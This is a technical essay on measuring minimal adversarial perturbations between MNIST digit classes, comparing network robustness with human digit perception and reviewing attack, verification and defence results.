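The L2 distance between a 1 and an 8 is the same in both directions, but the human minimum can differ. On a calculator, the two digits differ in five bars, or 45 pixels, so they are √45 = 6.71 apart. Suppose the five bars gradually darken and people start to answer 8 when the bars reach 30% of full ink, because even faint strokes stand out on a blank background. The human minimum from 1 to 8 is then 0.3 × 6.71, or about 2.0. From 8 to 1, the bars have to fade from full ink to 30%, a change of about 4.7. If a network switches after a change of 2 in both directions, the ratio of its minimum to the human minimum would be 1.0 going from 1 to 8 and 0.43 going from 8 to 1.

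The 30% is invented, but people do confuse some digits more often in one direction than the other. Keren and Baggen's students read a 7 as a 1 more than four times as often as the reverse, and a 4 as a 1 nearly seven times as often. In the fitted model, people were more likely to miss a bar that was there than to see one that wasn't, for most bars. Some confusions went the other way, such as 6 and 8, where the students read 6 as 8 about twice as often as 8 as 6. The students saw the digits for only a few milliseconds, so these results may not carry over to altered images that people can study at leisure.

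For networks, too, the difficulty of turning one digit into another depends on the direction. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tried to make a LeNet-type network classify each of 30,000 images as each of the nine other digits, covering all 90 ordered pairs. The attack turned two pixels at a time to full ink, up to a limit of 14.5% of the image. It succeeded 97.1% of the time, changing 32 pixels on average. Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to turn into other digits, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy, while 1 and 7 were very hard.

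Much of this pattern probably arises because the attack could only add ink. Extra ink can complete an 8, but it can't thin an 8 down to a 1. When the researchers allowed only erasing, the success rate fell to 64.7% over 9,000 attempts. They suggest that erasing removes information the network needs to classify the image at all. A fair comparison of directions should let the search both add and erase ink.

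One-way attacks are still useful. In a smaller trial with one image of each digit and no limit on the number of pixels changed, Papernot and colleagues made the network misread every digit as each of the other nine, for all 90 pairs, by only adding ink and again by only erasing it. No amount of erasing will make a thin 1 look like an 8 to a person, so the attack's success on that pair is enough to show that the network wasn't recognizing the digit by its shape.

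A large minimal perturbation can also be due more to one of the two classes than to the pair. Papernot and colleagues tracked the network's probabilities during the attack and found that difficult pairs took more change mainly because it was harder to move the image out of its source class. After that, reaching the target took about the same effort for every pair. The target class can also affect the result. Mądry and colleagues found that the last layer of their robust networks added very different constants to the ten class scores, whatever the image. They suspect that training had made the networks less likely to predict classes that are easy to attack. A low constant for 6 would make every digit harder to turn into a 6, including digits that already look like one. An experimenter who finds a large perturbation for 1 to 6 should therefore also measure the perturbations from 1 to other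 targets and from other digits to 6 before interpreting it.

### Differences between images of one digit

Some 1s are a bare vertical line, and others have a flag and a base. A 1 with a long flag already looks much like a 7. The 2020 demonstration had similar variation among its 2s. One turned into a 0 with no trace of the original digit, but the attempt on another largely failed, probably because of that digit's position in the frame.

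A network and people may be most likely to disagree about unusual 1s, which an experimenter would miss by testing only one typical image of each digit to save effort.

With many images per pair, averages run into trouble when some searches fail. The 32 pixels that Papernot and colleagues report is an average over successful attempts. Including the failures, which had used up the whole allowance, raises it to about 35. The gap is small overall, but the failures cluster in the difficult pairs, so leaving them out makes those pairs look easier than they are. The researchers tried to deal with this by repeating the attack at nine different limits and combining the results into a "hardness" score for each source class s and target class t:

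$$H(s,t)=\int_{\tau}\varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\,d\tau$$

Here τ is the success rate and ε is the average share of pixels changed at that success rate. The score is the area under the curve of ε against τ, which ends at the highest success rate the attack reached. As a result, a pair that is harder to attack can get a lower score. If a pair succeeds half the time with a steady 10% of pixels changed, its score is 0.5 × 10% = 5%. A pair that always succeeds with 6% changed scores 6% and so counts as harder. The median share of pixels changed is a simpler choice. Each failed search counts as a change larger than the limit, and the median is well defined as long as more than half of the searches succeed.

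### Fixing the pairs in advance

With 90 pairs and thousands of images, an experimenter who chooses what to show after seeing the results can support almost any conclusion. Suppose a network represents digits nothing like a person does, but each pair has a 5% chance of producing a convincing picture by luck. If the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one such picture among the 90 is 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or about 99%. Picking out failures after seeing the results can mislead in the same way, although a single clear failure does at least refute an exact match with human vision.

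Harding and colleagues picked the images with the largest changes, which makes sense for finding out whether people notice the changes but would inflate an estimate of the typical minimal perturbation. Ranking pairs by the hardness score would be worse, because it counts a pair as dissimilar when fooling the network takes a large change, so the network would pass the test by definition.

A sound protocol settles these choices before anyone attacks the network:

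1. Show people unaltered handwritten digits from many writers, briefly enough to cause errors, and record every answer. With 1,000 presentations of each digit, a confusion rate of 1% gives about 10 responses. That is enough to tell it from a rate of 3%, though not from 1.2%. Similarity ratings of the same digits can help to separate pairs that people almost never confuse.
2. Rank all 90 ordered pairs with these data and write the ranking down.
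3. Draw images at random, say 100 of each digit, and replace any that people or the network misread before alteration. With nine targets per image, this makes 9,000 targeted searches.
4. Use the same norm, search and limits for every pair, and let the search both add and erase ink.
5. Report the median, the spread and the number of failures for each ordered pair, and choose the pictures for publication at random.

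The searches need little computing time. Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per altered image in 2015, so 9,000 searches like theirs would take at most two and a half hours, though a more thorough search takes longer. People's time is scarcer, because estimating the human minimum means showing people many altered versions of each digit.

The ranking helps the experimenter decide where to spend that time. If a network sees digits as people do, its minimal perturbations should grow as the pairs become less similar, but the network in the calculator example needed a change of 2 for both pairs. A classifier that only compares pixels would also show some growth, because pixel overlap partly agrees with people's ratings. To distinguish such a classifier from a human-like one, the experimenter also needs the human minimum, and should measure it first for the least similar pairs in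 the ranking.

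## Finding the smallest change

Each of the 9,000 targeted searches in the protocol looks for d_M, the network's half of the ratio. With the pixel limits written out, the problem is:

$$\min_{r}\;\|r\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad M(x+r)=t\quad\text{and}\quad 0\le x_i+r_i\le 1\ \text{for every pixel } i$$

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues could only approximate the smallest change, and finding it is still hard. Most current networks use ReLUs, units that replace negative numbers with zero. *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* (2020) notes that even approximating the minimum is NP-hard for such networks. So no known method is both exact and fast on every network.

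### The linear case

The smallest change is easy to find for a classifier with no hidden layers, which scores each class as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Suppose the score for 1 exceeds the score for 6 by g. Let v be the weights for 6 minus the weights for 1. Each entry of v measures how much ink at that pixel favours a 6 over a 1, so a change r closes the gap when v · r reaches g.

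Under L2, the cheapest way to close the gap is to change each pixel in proportion to its entry in v. Under L-infinity, only the largest change counts, so every pixel may as well move by the full amount in whichever direction favours a 6. The two distances are:

$$d_2=\frac{g}{\|v\|_2}\qquad\qquad d_\infty=\frac{g}{\|v\|_1}$$

The L1 length in the second formula is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives both results. If the gap is 6 and v has an L2 length of 4 and an L1 length of 60, the L2 distance is 6/4 = 1.5 and the L-infinity distance is 6/60 = 0.1. Moving all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of 2.8 in L2, nearly twice the L2 minimum, so a search has to minimise the norm the experimenter reports.

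The true distance is at least as large as these formulas give, because they ignore the pixel limits and the other eight classes. On MNIST, a blank pixel can only gain ink and a full one can only lose it. If half of the L1 length belongs to pixels that would have to go past these limits, only 30 is left, and the L-infinity distance doubles to 0.2. The other classes matter because when the score for 6 reaches the score for 1, the score for 8 may be higher than both, and the change then has to grow until 6 has the highest score.

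### Searching with gradients

The boundaries of a network are curved, so no such formula applies, but the curves are often gentle. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight path from an image to its altered version and found that the target's score rises almost linearly along it. A gradient gives the best linear approximation at a point, which is why methods based on gradients work as well as they do. The three methods below all need the network's weights, the image and the target.

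**The penalty method.** An optimiser can't follow the condition M(x + r) = t, because the answer flips all at once. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty that shrinks gradually:

$$\min_r\;\|r\|_2^2+c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}Z_i(x+r)-Z_t(x+r),\;0\Big)$$

Z stands for the ten scores before the softmax. The penalty is the gap between the highest score and the target's score, and it is zero when the target's score is the highest. The constant c sets how heavily this penalty counts against the size of the change. If c is too low, the optimiser leaves the 1 almost as it was. If c is too high, the optimiser moves quickly to the nearest-looking 6 and does too little to keep the change small. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, trying 20 values with 10,000 optimisation steps each. To keep each altered pixel between 0 and 1, they write it as (tanh(w) + 1)/2 and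 optimise w.

The method returns an altered image and the L2 size of its change. For L0, Carlini and Wagner repeat the search, each time freezing the pixels that matter least. The main weakness is that the search can settle in a local minimum, where every small adjustment makes things worse although a smaller change exists elsewhere. They also compared seven penalties. The worst was cross-entropy, the loss earlier work had suggested most often, which produced changes about three times as large as the best penalty did. Its gradient is tiny near the original image and about half a million times larger near the altered one, so no single value of c works throughout the search.

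**Projected gradient descent** takes a size limit as an extra input. It repeatedly steps in the direction that favours the target, then brings every pixel back within the limit and the range from 0 to 1. It either returns an altered image or fails. To find the smallest change, the experimenter runs it at many limits and keeps the smallest success, as Carlini and Wagner did when they compared older attacks with their own. Halving the range from 0 to 1 ten times narrows the L-infinity size to within about 0.001.

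The halving raises the limit after each failure, but a search can fail even when an error is possible within the limit. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) checked projected gradient descent against an exact solver on MNIST. For one network design, trained and tested at a limit of 0.4, the descent produced errors on 39% of the test images, while the solver showed that errors were possible on 49%. Misses were far more likely when the true minimum was close to the limit, as it is in the last few halvings.

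Newer methods avoid the separate runs. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) adapted a form of projected gradient descent so that, within a single run, the limit shrinks after each success and grows after each failure.

DeepFool, a method by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the network as linear at the current image, finds the smallest change that would cross the linear boundary, applies it, and repeats until the network's answer changes. It then enlarges the total change by 2% to push the image over the actual boundary. On a LeNet-type MNIST network, DeepFool took 0.11 seconds per image, compared with more than 4 seconds for the original search by Szegedy and colleagues, and found slightly smaller changes.

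Yan, Guo and Zhang point out in *Deep Defense* (2018) that DeepFool's multiclass algorithm only needs a target label at each step, and an experimenter can set that label to 6 every time. Each step is still greedy, so the steps together may not take the shortest route. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), however, describes DeepFool as only an untargeted attack.

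### Searching with answers alone

Some searches use only the network's classification of each image, not its weights or scores. The first effective one for complex images was the Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The targeted version starts from an image already classified as the target, such as a real 6. It proposes a small random step along the decision boundary and slightly towards the original 1. If the network still classifies the image as a 6, the search keeps the step; otherwise it discards the step and tries another. The image moves closer to the 1 but is always classified as a 6, so the experimenter can stop at any time and have a valid result.

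On standard vision tasks, the search finds changes about as small as those from gradient methods. But *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) warns that a good result may take hundreds of thousands of updates. The search can also get stuck on the stretch of boundary near its starting image, so it makes sense to start from several different 6s.

Later methods use queries more efficiently. *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks* found smaller changes with HopSkipJump, one of these methods, than with the Boundary Attack. *ADBA* (2024) saves queries by comparing two directions at the same distance. If only one fools the network, that direction is better, so the method doesn't need to locate the boundary exactly along either.

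### When a large result means a weak search

All of these methods return only an upper bound on d_M, so a search that finds nothing below 5 may have been weak. Scionis and colleagues argue that standard evaluations can't distinguish a strong defence from a weak attack. This problem is worse for the digit test, because a weak attack makes a network look more human-like.

Even the choice of software can affect how small a change an attack finds. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, compared 102 attacks on photograph classifiers and scored each by how close it came to the best result from any of them. One version of projected gradient descent scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

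A gradient method can fail to find a small perturbation even when one exists, because the gradient may give it no useful direction. For example, the rounding step described earlier is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and the search fails without moving from the original 1. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's attacks later succeeded against it on every image they tried.

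Schott and colleagues attacked the network of Mądry and colleagues with the Boundary Attack, a gradient-free search, and found a median L2 change of 1.4. DeepFool's median on the same network was 9.0, larger than the 5.4 from Gaussian noise. An optimised search has clearly failed if it needs a larger change than random noise does, so noise is a useful check.

The Boundary Attack doesn't always find the smallest change. On an analysis-by-synthesis classifier with rounded inputs, the same researchers got a median change of 6.0 from the Boundary Attack and 1.4 from a version of DeepFool that estimates gradients by changing pixels slightly and measuring how the scores respond. An experimenter can't know in advance which search will fail on a new classifier.

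**Restarts and combinations.** To avoid local minima, researchers can run the same search from several random starting points. Carlini and Wagner draw these from a ball around the original image whose radius is the smallest change found so far. Researchers can also run different attacks and keep the smallest change found for each image. This can't make the estimate worse, because every result is an upper bound on the true minimum and the smallest is the tightest. Schott and colleagues found that the combination often beat every individual attack, because different attacks did best on different images.

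To find the smallest change, Scionis and colleagues divided a fixed number of passes through the network among current methods, including FMN, DDN, ALMA, PDPGD and σ-zero. With 12,000 passes per image under L2, nearly three quarters went to restarts and to runs aimed at particular wrong classes. Their experiments used photographs, so the best mixture for digits may differ. They also counted any wrong answer as a success, even in runs aimed at one class. For the digit test, the experimenter would have to keep only the images that the network classifies as 6.

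### Lower bounds and exact answers

Showing that a network needs a large change requires proving that no smaller one works. Such a proof, called a certificate, gives a lower bound on d_M.

The simplest way to prove a lower bound on the smallest change uses intervals. If every pixel can vary by up to 0.1, one can calculate the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer could take, then use those ranges to bound the second layer, and so on up to the ten scores. If the highest possible score for 6 is below the lowest possible score for 1, no change within 0.1 can produce a 6. The calculation is fast but pessimistic, because it allows every unit to take its worst value at once, which usually no single image can cause. More refined methods give tighter bounds, but these are still well below the true minimum. On small MNIST networks, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best certified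 lower bound under L-infinity was less than half of the true minimum.

Tjeng and colleagues knew the true minimum because they also computed it exactly. A ReLU is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input through unchanged. Once every unit's state is fixed, the whole network is linear and the problem is easy, but the number of combinations doubles with each undecided unit. They first used bounds like the ones above to find units that can't change state within the limit. Then they gave each undecided unit a variable that must be 0 or 1 and passed the problem to a mixed-integer solver, a program that can rule out large groups of combinations together.

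This preparation can greatly reduce the search. One convolutional network had 4,804 ReLUs, but on average only 121 of them could change state when each pixel moved by up to 0.1, and checking an image took 3.5 seconds. A network of the same design that was trained adversarially had 546 such ReLUs and took 136 seconds. The first network had been trained with a method that keeps a provable bound on the worst case, so whether an exact answer is practical depends on how the network was trained as well as on its size. The same training also made checks quick at a limit of 0.4, but the resulting network misclassified 26% of ordinary test digits, which rules it out as a model of human vision.

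In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues came closest to what the digit test needs. They took ten MNIST images and searched for the exact smallest change that would make a network classify each one as each of the nine wrong digits. Their solver, Reluplex, either finds a change within a given limit or proves that none exists, so repeatedly halving the search range is safe, which it isn't with projected gradient descent. The network had fewer than 100 hidden units and 97% accuracy, but under L-infinity the solver still finished only 38 of the 90 searches on the standard version and 81 on an adversarially trained version.

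In the finished L-infinity searches, the penalty method's changes were within about 12% of the minimum on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. If a search suggests a ratio of 0.75 and the true minimum is 40% smaller, the real ratio is 0.45. The errors also clustered. For a 9 shown to the adversarially trained network, the true minima were between 21% and 47% smaller than the search had found, so averaging over targets wouldn't have removed the error. Random steps before the descent barely helped, although a small step towards the known minimum did. I would still use restarts, because they justified a large share of the budget in the work of Scionis and colleagues, but they can't prove that a change is the smallest possible.

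Exact answers can also show that a defence has increased the smallest change needed, rather than only making it harder to find. On the 35 image and target pairs that Reluplex solved for both versions of the network, adversarial training raised the average minimum from 0.039 to 0.165.

Verification now has an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, where a program called α,β-CROWN came first. It uses a graphics processor to compute bounds on the network's outputs. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. For smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer solving. Most of these programs check whether any change within a fixed limit can alter the classification, so finding the smallest change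 means running them repeatedly, halving the range of possible limits each time. The difficulty also depends on the norm used to measure the change. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) could solve minimum-change problems under L1 only for its smaller MNIST networks.

Each proof above covers a single image. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) defines a guarantee for a whole source class, which is that no input the network assigns to that class with enough confidence will be reclassified as a chosen target class under a given kind of change. For the digit test, this would replace a sample of 1s with a statement about every input that the network classifies as a 1 with enough confidence, including many that no person would recognize as a 1.

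When the smallest change cannot be computed exactly, the experimenter can report a range. Suppose the best search finds a change of 3.0, a certificate rules out anything below 1.2, and the human minimum is 4. The ratio of the model's minimum to the human minimum then lies between 0.3 and 0.75. If more computing can only lower the upper figure, reporting 0.75 alone would be misleading.

### Controls

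**Random changes of equal size.** If random changes of the same size also make the network classify the image as a 6, the search has found nothing special. This is very unlikely in the linear example. In 784 dimensions, the component of a random unit vector along v is typically about 1/28, so a random change of size 1.5 moves the gap by about 0.2 instead of 6. A random change would typically need a size of 42 to close the gap, which is larger than the change of 28 needed to turn a blank image completely black.

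The experimenter should measure the noise after enforcing the pixel limits, because about half of the noise on a blank background is negative and the limits remove it. A stricter control keeps the values of the optimised change but shuffles them among pixels that started with the same amount of ink. This leaves the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms unchanged. If the network still classifies the image as a 6, the position of the ink hardly affects its classification, as might happen with the haze network in the invented case.

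**Straight blends towards a real target image.** Blending the 1 into a real 6 puts an upper bound on the smallest change that makes the network answer 6, as it does for people. Trying every 6 in the training set takes little compute, and any decent search should find a smaller change than the best blend. Suppose one of the 6s is 9 away and the network switches 40% of the way there, at a distance of 3.6. If the search returned 5, it missed a smaller change, and the experimenter should report a minimum of at most 3.6. People can name the same blends, which allows a direct comparison with the network. The comparison is limited because a blend looks like two faint digits on top of each other, which people may find odd in itself.

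A minimal perturbation ends so close to the boundary that rounding in the computer's arithmetic can change the answer. Ladner and colleagues had to revise the competition's rules because of such borderline cases. Requiring the classifier to identify the image as a 6 with a fixed level of confidence avoids this problem. Carlini and Wagner's method sets this level with κ, the lead that the target class must have over every other class. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) notes that the images are close to the boundary when κ is 0 and further from it as κ increases.

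The effect of a given κ depends on the scale of the network's scores. In the linear example, requiring a lead of 2 raises the L2 distance from 6/4 = 1.5 to 8/4 = 2. Doubling all the weights and constants leaves every classification and the boundary distance of 1.5 unchanged, but the distance for a lead of 2 becomes 14/8 = 1.75. A threshold on the softmax probability also depends on this scale. Schott and colleagues addressed this in their own classifier by adjusting the confidence formula until the median confidence on ordinary test digits was 0.9. An experimenter could rescale every network's scores to give the same median, then record the distance at which each image is first classified as a 6 and the distance at which the confidence in 6 reaches 0.9.

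## What the test shows about known digit classifiers

Standard digit networks fail the test. An attacker can make them output any class, whether or not it resembles the original digit, with changes so small that the picture usually looks the same. Several defences have made the necessary changes larger, but mainly as measured by the norm used in training. Most of these measurements date from 2015 to 2019, and few distinguish similar pairs of digits from dissimilar ones.

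### Standard networks

Carlini and Wagner give the most useful targeted results. They trained a convolutional network to 99.5% accuracy, took the first 1,000 test images, and searched for the smallest changes that would make the network classify them as other digits. Every search succeeded. The table shows the average size of the change for the easiest of the nine wrong digits, for one picked at random, and for the hardest.

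| Target | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 8.5 | 1.36 | 0.13 |
| Random | 16 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| Hardest | 33 | 2.60 | 0.23 |

Even the hardest target requires, on average, a smaller L2 change than filling seven blank pixels with ink, which is a change of √7, or 2.65. The hardest target requires about twice as much change as the easiest under L2, and nearly four times as many pixels under L0. This network places some digits further apart than others, but the averages don't show which ones.

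Carlini and Wagner published the altered images for one example of each digit, covering all 90 ordered pairs. They judged that almost all of the L2 images look just like the originals, and these must include most of the dissimilar pairs. The L0 changes are easier to see. The change from 7 to 6 was noticeable under all three norms, and people rarely confuse those two digits, which suggests that this pair, at least, is far apart for both the network and people. But this was a single 7, and a visible change is much smaller than redrawing the digit.

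They also attacked a blank image, looking for the smallest change that makes the network answer each digit. With no original digit in the picture, the result should show what the network requires of a 6. None of the digits was recognisable under any norm. (The blank image needed no change to count as a 1, and solid ink already counted as an 8.)

An earlier, weaker search made a digit classifier look more human-like. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot and colleagues also started from a blank image, and their attack drew a recognisable 0, 2, 3 and 5. Apparently, a search that uses more ink than it needs can draw the digit.

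The blank image is a slightly unfair test, though. The network must choose one of ten digits and has no option for an empty page, so a few specks may change a choice that was already arbitrary. Failures that start from a clear 1 are better evidence.

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) argues that, with ten classes, changing 11 pixels should be enough to reach any target. Its MNIST experiment found a set of 11 pixels that could turn one digit into any of the other nine, but no set of 10 that could. The same pixels worked for similar and dissimilar targets, which is hard to explain if the network recognises digits by their strokes. However, L0 doesn't limit how much each pixel changes, so these changes needn't be small under the other norms.

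Untargeted attacks stop at the nearest wrong answer, so they need less change than targeted ones. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), an ordinary MNIST network gets 91.9% of images right when each pixel can change by up to 0.03. Its accuracy falls to 74.6% at 0.05, 40.4% at 0.07 and 2.4% at 0.11. More than half of the images are therefore within 0.07 of a wrong answer, but these results don't show which wrong answer.

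### Distillation and Deep Defense

Defensive distillation only slightly increases the perturbation needed to make a network misread one digit as another. When Carlini and Wagner attacked a distilled network, the average L2 change for a random target was 2.2, compared with 1.76 for the standard network. For the hardest target, it was 2.9 compared with 2.60. The L-infinity results were almost the same for both networks. Distillation had made the scores before the softmax so large that the gradients of the final probabilities rounded to zero, which left older attacks without a usable gradient.

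Deep Defense, by Yan and colleagues, tries to enlarge the minimal perturbations directly. During training it runs DeepFool on each image x, divides the length of the resulting change Δ by the length of the image, and adds a penalty to the usual loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{\text{right}} e^{-c\,\|\Delta\|/\|x\|}\;+\;\lambda\sum_{\text{wrong}} e^{\,d\,\|\Delta\|/\|x\|}$$

The left sum covers correctly classified images and rewards larger changes needed to flip them. The right sum covers misclassified images and rewards smaller changes, since a mistake should be easy to undo. The exponential gives the most weight to fragile images. With c = 25, the value used in the MNIST experiments, a correctly classified image that flips after a relative change of 0.05 adds e^(−1.25), or 0.29, before multiplying by λ, while one that needs a change of 0.3 adds only 0.0006.

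The average L2 change that DeepFool needed rose from 0.81 to 1.64 on a fully connected network and from 1.48 to 2.05 on a LeNet. Accuracy on ordinary digits also rose slightly, to 98.65% and 99.34% respectively. The LeNet's accuracy against projected gradient descent with an L-infinity limit of 0.1 rose from 26% to 65%.

These are real gains, but the distances remain small. On the improved LeNet, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average L2 change of only 1.84, less than turning four pixels from black to white. All of these searches follow gradients, so the true minimum distances may be smaller still. DeepFool accepts any wrong answer, and Yan and colleagues report averages over the whole test set, so the results can't show whether a 1 became harder to turn into a 6 or only into a 7.

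### The network of Mądry and colleagues

Mądry and colleagues trained the best-known robust digit classifier adversarially, letting each pixel change by up to 0.3. It has two convolutional layers and a 1,024-unit layer, and it classifies 98.8% of ordinary test digits correctly. The same design with standard training gets 99.2% right, but perturbing the digits with a single gradient step of size 0.3 cuts that to 6.4%.

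The adversarially trained version keeps 95.6% accuracy against the single-step attack. Its accuracy is 93.2% against 40 steps of projected gradient descent and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. For a targeted version of the 40-step attack, Mądry and colleagues report one figure for all targets, 92.7%.

This result has held up well. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, reported that the network's accuracy was 88.42% under the best outside attack at that time. But when they raised the limit by a tenth, from 0.3 to 0.33, just beyond the perturbations used in training, their own attack cut the accuracy to 49.1%. There is no obvious reason why a person's ability to read a digit would drop sharply at that point.

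The weights help to explain where the robustness comes from. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and that each of those had a single non-zero weight. A filter like this can't detect an edge or a curve. It multiplies each pixel by a constant, subtracts another constant and replaces negative results with zero:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha x-\beta)$$

With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, a blank pixel that an attacker raises to 0.3 still gives zero, so the change never reaches the rest of the network. The first layer in effect passes on three copies of the image with different cut-offs. The network learned this sensible way to ignore faint grey without anyone building it in. This filtering has little to do with recognising loops or strokes, though the later layers may do some of that.

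Mądry and colleagues also tried building such features in by hand, without adversarial training. A simple attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image, so the cut-offs alone can't explain the whole effect.

*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) points out that an L-infinity limit of 0.3 allows an L2 change of up to 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. But training only covered L2 changes spread thinly over the image, so the network won't necessarily resist other large L2 changes. For example, filling two blank pixels is an L2 change of only 1.41, but it is well outside the training limit because each pixel changes by 1.

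Mądry and colleagues measured quite good accuracy against projected gradient descent at an L2 limit of 4.5. Longer and better searches have since found smaller adversarial perturbations. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) describes an attack on one image of a 0 that found a perturbation of size 4.4 after 1,000 iterations and 2.1 after 10,000. The paper attributes this slow progress to adversarial training, which leaves the gradients near zero in parts of the input space.

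Brendel and colleagues avoided those flat regions. Like the Boundary Attack, their search follows the decision boundary towards the original image, but it uses gradients to choose each step. The table compares its median L2 changes with those of Carlini and Wagner's penalty method on three MNIST networks. The provably defended network was trained with a method that bounds the worst case under L-infinity.

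| Network | Any wrong digit: penalty method | Any wrong digit: boundary search | Chosen target: penalty method | Chosen target: boundary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 3.24 | 1.15 | 4.79 | 1.70 |
| Provably defended | 2.78 | 1.62 | 4.06 | 2.31 |
| Distilled | 1.09 | 1.07 | 2.09 | 2.05 |

The network of Mądry and colleagues is the most robust of the three under the penalty method, but it is the easiest to move to a chosen target under the boundary search, easier even than the distilled network, whose defence does almost nothing. Its L2 distance of 1.70 is close to the 1.76 that Carlini and Wagner needed for a random target on a standard network, although theirs is a mean over a different set of searches. Under L2, adversarial training therefore seems to have brought this network little or no closer to human-like representation.

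### The reanalysis by Schott and colleagues

Lukas Schott and colleagues had already reached much the same view in 2018 in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*. They compared five classifiers with the trained network that Mądry and colleagues had released. Two were versions of their own analysis-by-synthesis classifier, which learns a generative model of each digit class and picks the class whose model best reproduces the image. The others were a standard network, the same design with pixels rounded to 0 or 1, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which picks the class of the most similar training image.

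The researchers ran many attacks on each classifier and recorded the size of the smallest successful change to each image as its distance. The distance was 0 if the classifier misread the original image and infinite if no attack succeeded. The median distance is therefore the size of change at which accuracy falls to 50%. All the distances are for untargeted changes and are not broken down by digit.

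| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Median L2 | Median L-infinity | Median L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 99.1% | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Standard network, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 0.9 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Nearest neighbour | 96.9% | 1.5 | 0.19 | 10 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
| Analysis by synthesis | 99.0% | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded pixels | 99.0% | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |

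The network of Mądry and colleagues has the lowest L0 median of all. Changing four pixels is enough to fool it on half of the images, compared with nine for the standard network. Random noise that sets pixels to blank or full ink fools it at a median of 13.5 pixels, compared with 44 for the standard network. This may be partly because its learned cut-offs block faint grey but let fully inked pixels through.

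Its L2 median of 1.4 is slightly below that of the nearest-neighbour classifier, which only compares pixels and does not represent strokes. Schott and colleagues describe the changes to the digits as clearly visible but making little sense to people. The changes that fool the standard network are almost invisible.

**Rounding.** The rounded standard network has the same L-infinity median as the network of Mądry and colleagues, 0.34, without adversarial training. But at the usual limit of 0.3, the adversarially trained network still gets 88% right and the rounded one 64%, so rounding reproduces much of the benefit but not all of it. Rounding may work better than the hand-built cut-offs because it removes small changes to full ink as well as to blank pixels.

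Rounding doesn't improve L2 robustness. The median L2 perturbation falls slightly, from 1.1 to 0.9, probably because rounding lets an attacker flip a pixel with a smaller change. To turn four blank pixels into ink, an attacker normally has to change each by 1, which is an L2 change of 2. With rounding, the attacker only has to change each by a little over 0.5, an L2 change of about 1, because the classifier then rounds them up to 1. The same thing seems to happen to analysis by synthesis, whose L2 median drops from 2.3 to 1.3 with rounded pixels while its L-infinity median nearly doubles.

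**Unrecognisable images.** After rescaling every classifier's probabilities as described earlier, Schott and colleagues also started from random noise and changed it until a classifier gave a chosen digit a probability of at least 90%. The standard network and the network of Mądry and colleagues both reached this confidence on images that nobody would recognise. Analysis by synthesis did not give confident answers to such images.

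These errors lie far from every real digit, like some of the squiggles that Yudkowsky expected, so the digit test would miss them.

### Analysis by synthesis

The classifier of Schott and colleagues uses a separate variational autoencoder for each digit. This is a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a code, and a decoder that turns a code back into an image. Here the code has only eight numbers, so the decoder for 6 can draw many different 6s but not any image whatsoever. Classification then works as follows:

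1. Ten autoencoders are ready in advance, each trained only on images of its own digit.
2. Given a new image, the classifier tries 10,000 random codes in each of the ten decoders and keeps the one that scores best for each digit.
3. It improves each of these codes with 20 steps of gradient descent. The encoders play no part at this stage, because an encoder is an ordinary network that small changes could fool.
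4. It scores each digit by how closely the best drawing matches the image, with a penalty for an unusual code.
5. A version of the softmax converts the ten scores into probabilities, and the digit with the best score wins.

In symbols, the score for digit y is:

$$\ell_y(x)=\max_z\Big[-\frac{\|G_y(z)-x\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}-K(z)\Big]+C$$

G_y(z) is the image that the decoder for y produces from the code z, K(z) is the penalty for an unusual code, and σ and C are constants. The rounded version rounds the image before step 2 and multiplies the ten scores by learned constants close to 1, which brings its accuracy back up to 99%.

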